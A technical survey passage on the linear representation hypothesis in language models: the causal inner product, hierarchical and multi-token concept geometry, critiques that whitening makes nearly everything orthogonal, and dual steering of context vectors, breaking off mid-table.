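For features without an opposite, such as "is an animal", Park and colleagues work in whitened coordinates in their follow-up paper. They start from the condition that steering towards "animal" should change nothing else. It should not alter the odds of "tiger" against "dog", since both are animals, or of "flower" against "car", since neither is. So the vector l_animal must have one dot product with all animal words and another, lower one with all other words. Shifting the origin can set the lower value to zero. The higher value then fixes the length of l_animal, through the condition

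l_animal · g(y) = ‖l_animal‖² for every animal word y.

Having a length as well as a direction allows one to add and subtract these vectors. That makes it possible to describe a hierarchy. Choosing "mammal" over other kinds of animal is a choice among animals, which steering towards "animal" should not affect. So l_animal is at right angles to l_mammal − l_animal. For the same reason it is at right angles to l_bird − l_mammal, and l_mammal − l_animal is at right angles to l_dog − l_mammal. The vector for "dog" therefore splits into three perpendicular parts:

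l_dog = l_animal + (l_mammal − l_animal) + (l_dog − l_mammal).

If each part had length 1, l_mammal would have length √2, l_dog would have length √3, and the cosine between "animal" and "dog" would be 0.58. So the vector for a general concept has a positive cosine with the vector for a more specific one, and only the successive refinements are orthogonal.

A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is represented as a polytope whose corners are the vectors of those values. In the conference poster *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, Park, Choe and colleagues add that the polytope is a simplex (a tetrahedron for four values) if every mix of probabilities over the values can be produced by some context.

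These right angles are defined by the causal inner product, so they depend on the covariance estimate and its assumptions. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to a simpler source, how often words occur near each other. Its theory predicts that the directions of greatest variance in word2vec vectors separate the branches of a WordNet tree, from coarse to fine. Language model vectors follow the same pattern. This explanation does not require concept directions to be exactly orthogonal, so finding a hierarchical arrangement in a model is weak evidence that they are.

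In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) keeps the whitened space but represents each concept as the region where several attributes hold, rather than as a single vector. "Bird" might be the region on the positive side of the directions for "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". "Eagle" adds "can hunt", so its region lies inside that of "bird". Each attribute has a threshold that separates objects with the attribute from those without it. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, a single shift of the vectors sets every threshold to zero.

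### Words of several tokens

In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) remove the restriction to single-token words. They find that, for most models, single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in the Open Multilingual WordNet, a database of words in many languages. Averaging the vectors of a word's tokens would lose the order of the tokens. For example, Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad", so the two words would have the same average.

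They therefore represent a word as an ordered sequence of unembedding vectors, one per token. If no vector in the sequence is a linear combination of the others, the sequence is called a frame. They report that this holds for over 99% of the words. For a word with token vectors a_1, a_2, … and another with b_1, b_2, …, the correlation is

ρ = (a_1^T M b_1 + a_2^T M b_2 + …) / √(k_1 k_2),

where k_1 and k_2 are the numbers of tokens, M is again Cov(γ)^(−1), and the sum stops at the end of the shorter word. A concept is then the frame that lies closest, on average, to all the words that share it. To get male⇒female, Valois and colleagues take the frame closest to the difference between the frames for "woman" and "man".

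The formula compares the tokens at the same position in two words, although those tokens may not play the same part. The extension also covers only half of the original theory, because Valois and colleagues do not derive a counterpart of λ_W, a context vector that changes a concept. To influence the text, they take the model's most likely next tokens and pick the one that best matches the concept, measuring the match by applying ρ to the most recent context vectors. As written, this puts M between a word vector and a context vector, whereas the softmax formula uses a plain dot product.

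To handle names that span several tokens, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses representations from the middle layers, which the theory of Park and colleagues does not cover.

### Directions from activations

Nguyen and Leng use contrasting prompts instead of word pairs. They define a concept as a unit vector in an ideal space that corresponds to the whitened space, and a matrix Ψ maps the model's internal vectors into this space. They consider Ψ = I, which leaves the vectors unchanged, and Ψ = Cov(γ)^(1/2), which whitens context vectors.

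For each pair of prompts, they take the difference δ_i between the model's internal vectors, map it into the ideal space and scale it to length 1. They then assume that the results scatter around the concept's direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. The most likely centre is the sum of the scaled vectors. Mapped back into the model, the estimated direction is proportional to

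Σ_i δ_i / ‖Ψδ_i‖.

This is a weighted sum of the raw differences. With Ψ = I, every prompt pair counts equally, however large its difference. With whitening, ‖Ψδ_i‖² equals δ_i^T Cov(γ) δ_i, the variance across the vocabulary of the logit changes that δ_i causes at the last layer, so pairs that cause a larger variance count for less.

The covariance has a much smaller role here than in the original recipe, where it turns an output direction into a context direction. Here the differences are already in the context space, and the covariance only sets their weights. With a single prompt pair, both choices of Ψ give the same direction. The method also has no condition like λ_W · γ_Z = 0 to separate the concept from others. Nguyen and Leng allow δ_i to come from any layer. But before the last layer, δ_i · γ(y) is no longer the change in a word's logit, so weighting by Cov(γ) is justified only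 by analogy.

### Which changes of coordinates should a claim survive?

Each extension keeps some geometry that training does not determine. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about linear representations should therefore state which transformations of the vectors it ignores. They distinguish three nested sets:

| Transformations | What they allow | What stays the same |
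|---|---|---|
| Affine | any invertible matrix, plus a shift | lines, subspaces and their dimensions |
| Similarities | rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling | also angles and cosines |
| Isometries | rotations, reflections and shifts | also lengths and distances |

A claim about the model is stronger if it holds under more transformations. For example, the differences within all gender pairs stay parallel under any affine transformation, but gender and language are guaranteed to stay at right angles only under similarities, unless the claim also names an inner product that changes along with the vectors.

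Yao and colleagues give a general explanation of why reading a concept and changing it take different directions. If an invertible matrix A transforms the model's internal vectors, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become A^(−T)w to give the same readings. They prove that the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently under every such A sends every probe to zero. A fixed inner product allows a consistent conversion under isometries, the transformations that preserve it. If only the direction matters, the conversion also works under similarities, which may scale all lengths by a common factor as well.

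The covariance recipe works for every A, as the section on whitening showed. It does not contradict the proof, because the inner product is not fixed and Cov(γ) changes with the unembedding vectors. The drawback is that the result depends on the whole vocabulary as well as on γ_W. Yao and colleagues credit Park and colleagues with making their geometry explicit, so that disagreement about it can be stated precisely as a question about which inner product supports the right angles.

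The transformations that must be allowed depend on the architecture and the layer. Yao and colleagues argue that they should include at least every transformation that the network's weights can absorb without changing its output. For the query and key vectors inside an attention layer, this can include any invertible matrix, so cosines between them may depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. The same change of weights doesn't affect the residual stream. At the last layer, the final normalisation gives each context vector a standard size, so a transformer could not produce A^(−T)λ(x) for every A without an additional matrix. The softmax formula therefore allows somewhat more transformations than an actual network does.

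Yao and colleagues also object to copying a direction from one layer to another just because the vectors have the same number of entries. Such a transfer needs an explicit map between the layers. The causal inner product does not provide one, because it relates λ(x) only to the output matrix.

One reply to their argument is that training produces one set of weights, and the angles in those weights are facts about that model. They accept this, but ask researchers to show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs before treating them as more than a property of one set of weights.

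## Does the causal inner product capture meaning in trained models?

The covariance formula, λ_W = Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_W, works only if causally separable concepts are roughly uncorrelated across the vocabulary, which training does not guarantee. Park and colleagues tested it first on LLaMA-2-7B and later on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. Critics then reproduced some of the same geometry with meaningless word lists and with untrained vectors. The language-model tests below all use the unembedding vectors or the final context embedding λ(x), so they give no direct evidence about middle layers.

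### Do the word pairs of a concept share a direction?

Park and colleagues took 22 of their 27 concepts from the Big Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs. These include verb endings ("add"/"adding"), plurals, comparatives and capital cities. Four more are language pairs such as French⇒Spanish, and the last is frequent⇒infrequent, which pairs a common word with a rarer synonym ("bad"/"terrible").

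For each concept, Park and colleagues estimated γ_W from all the word pairs except one, then projected the difference vector of the omitted pair onto it. Leaving the pair out is important because any pair that contributes to an average will align with it. For example, if four unrelated pairs had difference vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, each vector would have a cosine of 0.5 with their average. As a baseline, the researchers projected the difference vectors of 100,000 random word pairs.

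For 26 of the 27 concepts, the omitted pairs aligned with γ_W much more than random pairs did. The one failure was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus"/"seats".

This result is weaker than Definition 2.1, which requires all the differences to be parallel, and it leaves open what the shared direction means. In thing⇒color, which includes "ant"/"black", the second word of every pair is a colour. Any colour minus any thing contains the same general shift from things to colours, so the pairs might align even if things and colours were matched at random. Parts have less in common with each other than colours do, which may be why thing⇒part failed. A baseline of random words from the whole vocabulary cannot show whether the direction represents the colour of a particular thing or only the general shift.

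### Are separable concepts orthogonal?

Park and colleagues then computed the causal inner product for every pair of the 27 directions and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most of the 351 values are near zero. The larger ones form blocks, one for the ten verb concepts and another for the four language pairs.

Some of this block structure follows arithmetically from verb concepts sharing words. The pairs "accept"/"accepts" and "accept"/"accepted" belong to different concepts, but both differences subtract the vector of "accept". They would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the three word vectors had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other. Lower⇒upper also overlaps with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, which is more interesting because capitalisation and translation lists do not obviously share words. Park and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because French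 and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns.

They also checked the assumption behind the recipe by plotting the scores λ_W · γ and λ_Z · γ for all 32,000 tokens. The scores were uncorrelated for separable concepts. But the covariance of these scores is

λ_W^T Cov(γ) λ_Z = γ_W^T Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_Z,

which is the number already in the heatmap. The check had to agree with it.

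An appendix repeats the heatmap with the ordinary (Euclidean) dot product. Park and colleagues were surprised that this worked fairly well on LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were close to orthogonal without any correction. They speculate that initialisation or training favours unembedding vectors with roughly equal variance in all directions, so dividing by the covariance changes little. The causal inner product still did better in some cases. Under the Euclidean one, frequent⇒infrequent overlapped with many concepts that should be separable from it, and English⇒French had little overlap with the other language pairs. Under the causal one, English⇒French overlapped with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but not with German⇒Spanish. Shared French words would normally create an overlap under either inner product, so the difference is some evidence for the causal one.

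The gap was much larger on Gemma-2B. The Euclidean heatmap showed no sensible pattern, while the causal one looked much as it had on LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues point out that Gemma also uses its unembedding vectors as token embeddings, which might give the origin of the space a meaning. But a shift of the origin can't fully explain the gap, because it cancels when one word vector is subtracted from another. The two heatmaps can differ only through the covariance, so Gemma's unembedding vectors must vary far more in some directions than in others.

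### Probing and steering the final context vector

To test γ_W as a probe, Park and colleagues collected 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts of random length from Wikipedia. In each, the next word came from a bilingual dictionary's list of matching words, such as "musique" and "música". When γ_W was the French⇒Spanish direction, the score γ_W · λ(x) was generally negative for French contexts and positive for Spanish ones. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages.

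The softmax formula makes the French⇒Spanish score proportional to the average log-odds of the Spanish word against the French word over the 35 pairs used to estimate γ_W. Any model that gives French words more probability in French text and Spanish words more probability in Spanish text will pass this test. The result confirms that an average over 35 pairs is a usable language detector, but it is not evidence for the causal inner product, which affects only the length of γ_W here.

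The steering test depends on the inner product. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for prompts that "king" should complete and kept the 15 for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. They added αλ_C to the final context vector λ(x), for various concepts C and α from 0 to 0.4, and tracked the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king". Steering towards female raised the log-odds of "queen" and left those of "King" roughly constant. Steering with lower⇒upper raised the log-odds of "King" and left those of "queen" roughly constant, and steering with French⇒Spanish changed neither.

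The change in log-odds between "queen" and "king" is αλ_C · (γ("queen") − γ("king")), which does not depend on the prompt, so the fifteen prompts are not fifteen separate tests. The capitalisation result also repeats the orthogonality test in another form, because λ_C · (γ("King") − γ("king")) is the causal inner product of γ_C with a word difference. The new information is in the most likely words over the whole vocabulary, which do depend on the prompt. The table gives the top word at each strength for the three prompts that Park and colleagues report in full.

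| Prompt | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

For "Long live the", the list at α = 0.4 continues with "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women", and "king" has dropped out of the top five. This is good evidence that the direction carries gender, since nothing in the method singles out "lady". The other two rows are less clear evidence. According to Park and colleagues, "em" is the first piece of words like "emperor", so steering towards female at α = 0.2 made the start of a male title the most likely continuation. In the third row they count "her" as a female word, but it already ranked fourth before any steering, and "usually a her" makes sense only if "her"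 begins a longer word, probably "hereditary". Steering raises it anyway because the pronoun uses the same vector.

### Categories from WordNet

In their follow-up paper, Park and colleagues tested the version of the theory for categories like "animal" on a much larger scale. They used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet that have at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. The word list for each category includes plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms.

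They first whitened the unembedding vectors. For each category w they then calculated a direction from the mean E(g_w) and covariance Cov(g_w) of the category's own words:

direction of w ∝ Cov(g_w)^(−1) E(g_w).

This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. It favours directions along which the category's words all have nearly the same value, far from zero, as the theory requires. With 2,048 dimensions and often only a few dozen words, Cov(g_w) is not invertible, so they used a correction called shrinkage.

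The most informative test uses 70% of the words in each list to estimate the direction and the other 30% to check it. Words in the category should score 1 and other words 0. On average, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector of "sandwich", the held-out scores fell to about 0. So the vectors of animal words share something that also applies to animal words not used in the estimate. The results were largely the same for LLaMA-3-8B.

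They also measured how log-odds change after adding a unit step from one parent category to another, such as plant⇒animal. The ± values are standard deviations over all pairs of words from the two categories.

| Step added | Change for that contrast | Contrast lower in the hierarchy | Change for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
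| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but individual pairs fit it less closely. The log-odds of a mammal–reptile pair one standard deviation from the mean change by more than 1, which multiplies its odds by about 3. Unlike the split test, this one estimated the directions from complete word lists, so it has no held-out words.

Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the step from the parent to its child, for example between ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. The theory predicts a cosine of 0, and the measured values were close to 0 for both nouns and verbs. Without whitening, the cosines on Gemma were clearly not zero.

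### The objection that nearly everything is orthogonal

Satvik Golechha and Nandi Schoots challenged the first version of these results in a 2024 blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They expanded the argument with Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong and Neeraj Kayal in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on word lists that should not have produced the predicted geometry.

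One set of word lists covered emotions, with categories such as joy ("mirth", "bliss") and sadness ("anguish", "melancholy"). Another had five deliberately nonsensical categories of about a hundred unrelated things each, the first beginning with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". In the critics' plots, the nonsense categories were as orthogonal as the animal ones and also formed a simplex. Joy and sadness looked orthogonal too, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions. As a last control, the critics replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random one, and the animal words still gave orthogonal vectors and polytopes.

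Golechha and colleagues explain this by the whitening step and the number of dimensions. They begin with a vocabulary no larger than the number of dimensions, where whitening can make all the word vectors orthogonal. Suppose there are six tokens, a to f, with orthogonal vectors of length 1. Declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and let "lant" be a kind of blegg whose only member is a. The critics represent "blegg" by the sum a + b + c, but then blegg · (lant − blegg) is 1 − 3 = −2, so the orthogonality they claim does not hold. The average, which is what the theory's own scaling rule gives, repairs the example:

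blegg = (a + b + c)/3, lant = a,

blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = 1/3, so blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0.

This is the relation that Park and colleagues tested for "animal" and "mammal", and here it holds for invented categories.

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be orthogonal. But the cosine of two random directions in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which is about 0.022 for Gemma and 0.016 for LLaMA-2. Whitening pushes the cosines in a trained vocabulary towards those of random directions. If the whitened vectors all had the same length, the average squared cosine between two randomly drawn words would be exactly 1/n, whatever the model had learned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that near-orthogonality counts as a finding only if the measured cosines are clearly smaller than 1/√n.

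They also point out that the definition of a causal inner product requires separable concepts to be orthogonal but doesn't require related concepts to be non-orthogonal. An inner product that made nearly everything orthogonal would satisfy the definition.

Their argument about polytopes is simpler. A few vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in the same plane, so four categories will almost always form a tetrahedron. It would take on the order of 2^1024/2048 categories for a random vector to have a real chance of landing inside the polytope of the others.

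### The reply, and what the controls leave standing

One of the criticised researchers conceded in the comments under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. A later revision added the WordNet controls with shuffled vectors.

The reply rejected the result for joy and sadness. The critics had plotted the words in the plane of "sadness" and "all emotions" without estimating a vector for joy, so the plot contained no information about it. With the critics' own word lists, the cosine between the joy and sadness vectors was 0.22, ten times the standard deviation for random directions in Gemma. The two vectors are therefore neither orthogonal nor opposite. The hierarchical theory also predicts a positive cosine for two kinds of emotion, because they should share an "emotion" component.

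The critics answered that they still worried about steering, because it would be useful to move from sad to happy and back along one line. The theory does provide such a line, the difference ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness. Subtracting ℓ_sadness alone should make sad words less likely without making joyful ones more likely.

In their revised paper, Park and colleagues concede part of the argument about hierarchies. They show that shuffled vectors also give orthogonal parent and child steps, as long as the child's word list is a subset of the parent's. Suppose the parent has N words whose vectors are orthogonal and have squared length d. Their average v has squared length d/N, and its dot product with each word's vector is also d/N. The average of any subset therefore has a dot product of d/N with v too, so the step from v to that average is orthogonal to v, whatever the words mean. The same reasoning suggests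 that the steering results in the table above, which had no held-out words, would have the same general pattern for arbitrary word lists.

To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for every category, so that a child's words were no longer all in the parent's sample. The cosines stayed close to 0 with the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled ones. The simplified calculation gives about −0.19 for a parent with three times as many words as its child. Animal words left out of the parent's sample therefore still had the parent's component when the vectors were real, but not when they were shuffled.

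They also ran a control that replaced the parent with a random category, and its cosines were far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this result nearly trivial. A child vector is nearly orthogonal to a random category vector r, so its dot product with r is about 0 and the dot product of (child − r) with r is about −‖r‖². For vectors of equal length, this gives a cosine of about −0.71 regardless of what the vectors mean. Lee and colleagues conclude that the critique weakened the original claims about orthogonality. Their objection to the random-parent control does not apply to the split samples, which are better evidence.

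After the exchange, a near-zero inner product between gender and language is weak evidence that the model treats them as independent, because unrelated directions would give the same value. The simplices are even less informative. One reader repeated that test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again found simplices, although they were smaller than those for the animals. The size of a simplex might therefore be informative, even though its shape is not.

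The positive results hold up better. High dimensions and whitening don't make a held-out word pair line up with the other pairs for its concept, and they don't make held-out animal words score near 1 on the "animal" direction. They also wouldn't put "lady" and "woman" among the five most likely words after "Long live the".

Even trivial orthogonality is useful in practice. If λ_W is nearly orthogonal to an off-target word difference, for whatever reason, adding λ_W leaves that pair's log-odds almost unchanged, though the probabilities can still change. On Gemma, adding the raw γ_W would be riskier, because the directions of separable concepts overlap under the ordinary dot product. The critique therefore weakens the claim that the orthogonality reveals semantic structure more than it weakens the recipe for building last-layer steering vectors.

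### Language pairs in newer models

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept the objection that whitening in many dimensions can make unrelated directions nearly orthogonal, so in *When Language Representations Interact* they looked mainly at which directions were not orthogonal. They studied four Germanic and four Romance languages, which form 28 pairs, and three non-linguistic concepts in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B.

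Projections of omitted word pairs, as in the LLaMA-2 test, were clearly separated from those of random pairs for simple concepts like male⇒female and partly separated for most language pairs. The projections were weakest for closely related or less well represented languages, such as Dutch and Swedish. In the heatmaps, language pairs with no language in common mostly had values near zero. The remaining overlaps matched known relationships between languages, and German pairs also overlapped with capitalisation, as in LLaMA-2.

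How much this adds depends on where the overlaps come from. Of the 378 comparisons between two language pairs, 168 share a language. If the lists used the same words, English⇒French plus French⇒German would equal English⇒German exactly, so overlaps among these would be expected with any set of vectors. Overlaps between pairs without a common language are stronger evidence, but related languages also share spellings. For example, "casa" means "house" in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and can be the same token, with the same vector, in all three. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap may come from such surface features. It is hard to say how much without a shuffled control like the one for WordNet.

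The probe results are similarly ambiguous. Directions involving French or Spanish separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while male⇒female did not. Italian⇒Portuguese also separated them to some extent, which Marinov and colleagues attribute to structure shared within the Romance family. They also found that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron roughly orthogonal to a common "Germanic" direction. The tetrahedron was almost inevitable, by the convex-hull argument. The finding that closely related languages are closer to each other within it is more substantial, but it is subject to the same doubt about shared spellings.

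When Marinov and colleagues added language directions to the context vector, with strengths from 0 to 1, the log-odds shifted steadily in the expected direction in all three models. Control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the tokenizer split words. The theory covers the choice of a single token, but generating a sentence in another language takes many consecutive tokens. All eight languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so the study does not show whether the pattern extends to languages such as Arabic or Japanese.

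### Statistical tests of linearity

Most of the evidence so far is plots, which don't show how strong an alignment must be to count as evidence. Lee and colleagues found only a few papers that use a formal statistical test of the linear representation hypothesis, and they describe two.

In the first, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how well embeddings line up with attributes such as gender, age and occupation, and compared the result with what they got after randomly shuffling which attributes were paired with which embeddings. The real pairing gave a significantly stronger linear relationship and better predictions for unseen combinations of attributes, which they made by adding up the attributes' contributions. Like the shuffled vectors in the WordNet tests, the permutation keeps the geometry of the vectors but destroys their link to meaning.

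The second, by Reizinger and colleagues (2025), concerns image models. They tested whether a linear function of the second-to-last layer of two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, could predict human annotations of properties like an object's size or position. Accuracy was significantly above chance.

Lee and colleagues see two problems with such tests. First, researchers must specify what the vectors would look like without linear representations, and rejecting that description does not establish that the representations are linear. For example, showing that the vectors do not follow a multivariate normal distribution leaves many non-linear alternatives. Second, the tests need assumptions about the data, such as a particular distribution for the hidden attributes, which are hard to justify beyond the dataset being tested. As Lee and colleagues describe them, neither test involves the causal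 inner product, so they support linearity without favouring one way of measuring angles.

Lee and colleagues propose instead that researchers specify one model, one layer, one feature, one dataset and a tolerated error for every claim. Researchers should also state whether they are claiming that a linear function can recover the feature or that the model uses it. These two claims are unusually close for the LLaMA-2 tests. After computing λ(x), the model only takes dot products with the unembedding vectors and applies the softmax, so any information in γ_W · λ(x) directly affects the odds between the words of a pair. At earlier layers, many further computations follow, so a linear function may recover a feature that the model does not use.

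## Can a direction that reads a concept also be used to change it?

Researchers often steer a model by adding a multiple of a probe's weight vector β to the vector λ that the probe reads. In the four-word example, adding the gender probe (1, 0) also made the model more likely to write French. Park, Nief and colleagues argue that adding a probe is a mistake in general. They propose dual steering, which corrects the probe differently in each context. Their theorem and experiments concern the final context embedding λ(x).

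### A probe is not a displacement

A probe maps a context vector to a number. An unembedding vector γ(y) does the same, since its dot product with a context vector λ is a logit, so probes belong with the unembedding vectors rather than the context vectors. Park, Nief and colleagues call the space of context vectors the primal space and the space of probes the dual space.

As an earlier section explained, a change of coordinates that leaves every prediction unchanged transforms probes and context vectors by different matrices, unless the change is a rotation or reflection. Adding the corresponding probe to the context vectors of two models with identical predictions can therefore have different effects.

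To avoid this, Park, Nief and colleagues measure change by the model's predictions. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P ‖ Q), the average under P of log P(y) − log Q(y). It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Let S(λ) be the logarithm of the softmax total, so that log P(y | λ) = λ · γ(y) − S(λ). Averaging the difference of two such expressions under the first context gives

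D(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = S(λ′) − S(λ) − φ(λ) · (λ′ − λ), where φ(λ) = E[γ | λ].

Here φ(λ) is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by their probabilities in that context. It is also the gradient of S at λ. The right-hand side is therefore the height of the curve S above its tangent at λ, which is a Bregman divergence.

The map from λ to φ(λ), the dual map, gives each context a second set of coordinates. Since φ(λ) is an average of unembedding vectors, it lies in the same space as the probe. For the context (−1, −1) in the four-word example, "queen" has probability 0.237, "roi" 0.087 and "reine" 0.032, so

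φ = 0.237 (1, 0) + 0.087 (1, 1) + 0.032 (2, 1) = (0.39, 0.12).

The second coordinate is the total probability of the two French words, 12%.

Moving in a straight line between two contexts has different effects in the primal space, which holds the context vectors, and in the dual space. Park, Nief and colleagues tested this in MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, with the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog". At the midpoint of the two context vectors, a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable than for either caption alone. At the midpoint of the two dual vectors, the probability was spread over pictures that suited one caption or the other. The primal midpoint favours outputs that fit both contexts, while the dual midpoint corresponds to a mixture of the two distributions.

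### Steering in the dual space

Dual steering adds the probe to φ(λ) instead of λ:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + tβ.

The next step is to find the context vector λ_t that has this dual vector. In the four-word example, moving φ along β = (1, 0) changes only its first coordinate, so the total probability of the French words stays at 12%. Adding (2, −2) to the context vector (−1, −1), the step that worked in the earlier table, moves φ from (0.39, 0.12) to (0.85, 0.12). Adding (2, 0) instead moves φ to (1.23, 0.50), which raises the French total to 50%.

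Theorem 3.1 in Park, Nief and colleagues covers any probe that gives the concept's probability exactly, meaning that P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β · λ + b) for every λ, where σ is the logistic function. Many context vectors λ raise the probe's score to a given target c. If one of them has the smallest divergence D(P_λ0 ‖ P_λ) from the starting predictions, then by the theorem it lies on the dual steering path.

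By the formula above, minimising the divergence means minimising S(λ) − φ(λ_0) · λ over all λ with β · λ = c. The gradient of this expression is φ(λ) − φ(λ_0). At the minimum, the gradient must have no component along the plane β · λ = c, so it must be a multiple of β.

A small total change is not quite the aim, because the intended change of concept counts towards it. The second half of the theorem therefore assumes that the distribution is concept-factorizable. This means that the model's choice of gender is independent of its choice of word pair, and that words outside the pairs, such as "friend", have no gender. The divergence then splits into two parts:

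D(P_λ0 ‖ P_λ) = m · D(gender before ‖ gender after) + D(off-target before ‖ off-target after).

Here m is the total probability of the gendered pairs before steering. In the off-target distribution, each pair counts as one item, so "father" and "mother" share an entry and "friend" has its own. Once c is fixed, the first part is the same for every candidate λ, so dual steering also minimises the off-target change.

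Both assumptions are strong. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a distribution factorizes in this way exactly when all the counterfactual pairs have the same log-odds. Definition 2.1 allows the pairs to have different multipliers, and an earlier example breaks the condition with pairs that have log-odds of 1 and 2 in the same context. The probe assumption also failed in the experiments on Gemma and MetaCLIP-2 described in the section on the two directions. The first half of the theorem does not need factorization, but it assumes that a closest point exists.

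Plain addition of δ to λ minimises the divergence with its arguments swapped, D(P_λ ‖ P_λ0), among contexts with a given value of δ · φ(λ). Because of the swap, the factor m becomes the probability of the gendered pairs after steering, so one way to make the total small is to move probability out of the pairs. Park, Nief and colleagues use this to explain why plain addition often makes unrelated words more likely on the way to the target.

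### The algorithm

Finding λ_t from φ(λ_t) has no simple formula, so the algorithm takes many small steps. A small change Δλ moves φ(λ) by approximately Cov[γ | λ] Δλ, where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by their current probabilities. To move φ along β, the change must therefore satisfy Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ for a small ε. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

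1. Compute the next-word probabilities at λ and the covariance Cov[γ | λ].
2. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI) v = β, where α is now a small positive constant and I the identity matrix.
3. Replace λ by λ + ηv/‖v‖, where η is the step size.

Without α, step 2 often has no solution. An average of unembedding vectors always lies within the region those vectors enclose, so some points φ(λ_0) + tβ correspond to no context. The problem arises even at the start if the model is nearly certain of the next word. Park, Nief and colleagues give the example of a context in which only "father" and "uncle" have any probability. The covariance then contains variation between these two words but none between "father" and "mother", so no small step can move φ towards "mother".

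Adding αI makes the matrix invertible. It changes little in directions where the unembedding vectors already vary a lot. In directions with almost no variation, v is close to β/α, so the step is close to plain addition of β. The early steps thus spread the probability over more words. Once "mother" has a noticeable share of the probability, the covariance contains the gender direction and the steps follow the dual path more closely. In the experiments, the movement of φ was imperfectly aligned with β at first, then became better aligned, and became less aligned again as φ approached the edge of the region.

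The calculation takes a lot of compute because it uses the whole vocabulary at every step. For Gemma-3-4B, whose vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, Park, Nief and colleagues kept only the 20,000 most probable tokens and solved the equation approximately in 20 iterations, with α = 0.005. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses the same type of regularised step, with a general matrix in place of I, and calls it a natural-gradient step.

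### A fixed covariance and one that follows the context

The causal inner product also multiplies a word-side direction by an inverse covariance, Cov(γ)^(−1). Cov(γ) weights every word in the vocabulary equally, while Cov[γ | λ] weights each word by its current probability. The two covariances are equal when all words are equally likely, for instance at λ = 0.

Both recipes can be understood as ways of changing the probe's score while disturbing the word logits as little as possible. A small step v changes the logit of each word y by v · γ(y). According to *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), the leading term of the resulting KL divergence is half the variance of these logit changes under the current probabilities. The step that minimises this term for a given rise in β · λ is therefore proportional to Cov[γ | λ]^(−1) β. The fixed recipe minimises the variance with all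 words weighted equally, so after "Long live the" a change to the logit of "toaster" counts as much as a change to that of "queen".

In the four-word example the weights make no difference, because the model's choice of gender is independent of its choice of language in every context. The covariance therefore always gives the direction (1, −1). Adding "friend" makes the direction depend on the context. An earlier section gave "friend" the vector (3, 0), but this example uses (0, 1) for convenience. At λ = (0, 0), all five words have a probability of 20%, the covariance has the rows (0.56, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.24), and the direction is (1, −0.5). At λ = (ln 2, 0), the probabilities are 10% for "king", 20% for "queen", 20% for "roi", 40% for "reine" and 10% for "friend". The covariance then has the rows (0.56, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.21), and the direction is about (1, −0.76). The fixed covariance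 would give (1, −0.5) in both contexts.

The table compares four ways to steer from λ = (0, 0) until the female word in each pair is four times as likely as the male one. The last column gives the theorem's off-target divergence. The theorem applies exactly here because both gender pairs always have the same log-odds.

| Method | Final λ | king + queen | roi + reine | friend | Off-target divergence |
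|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
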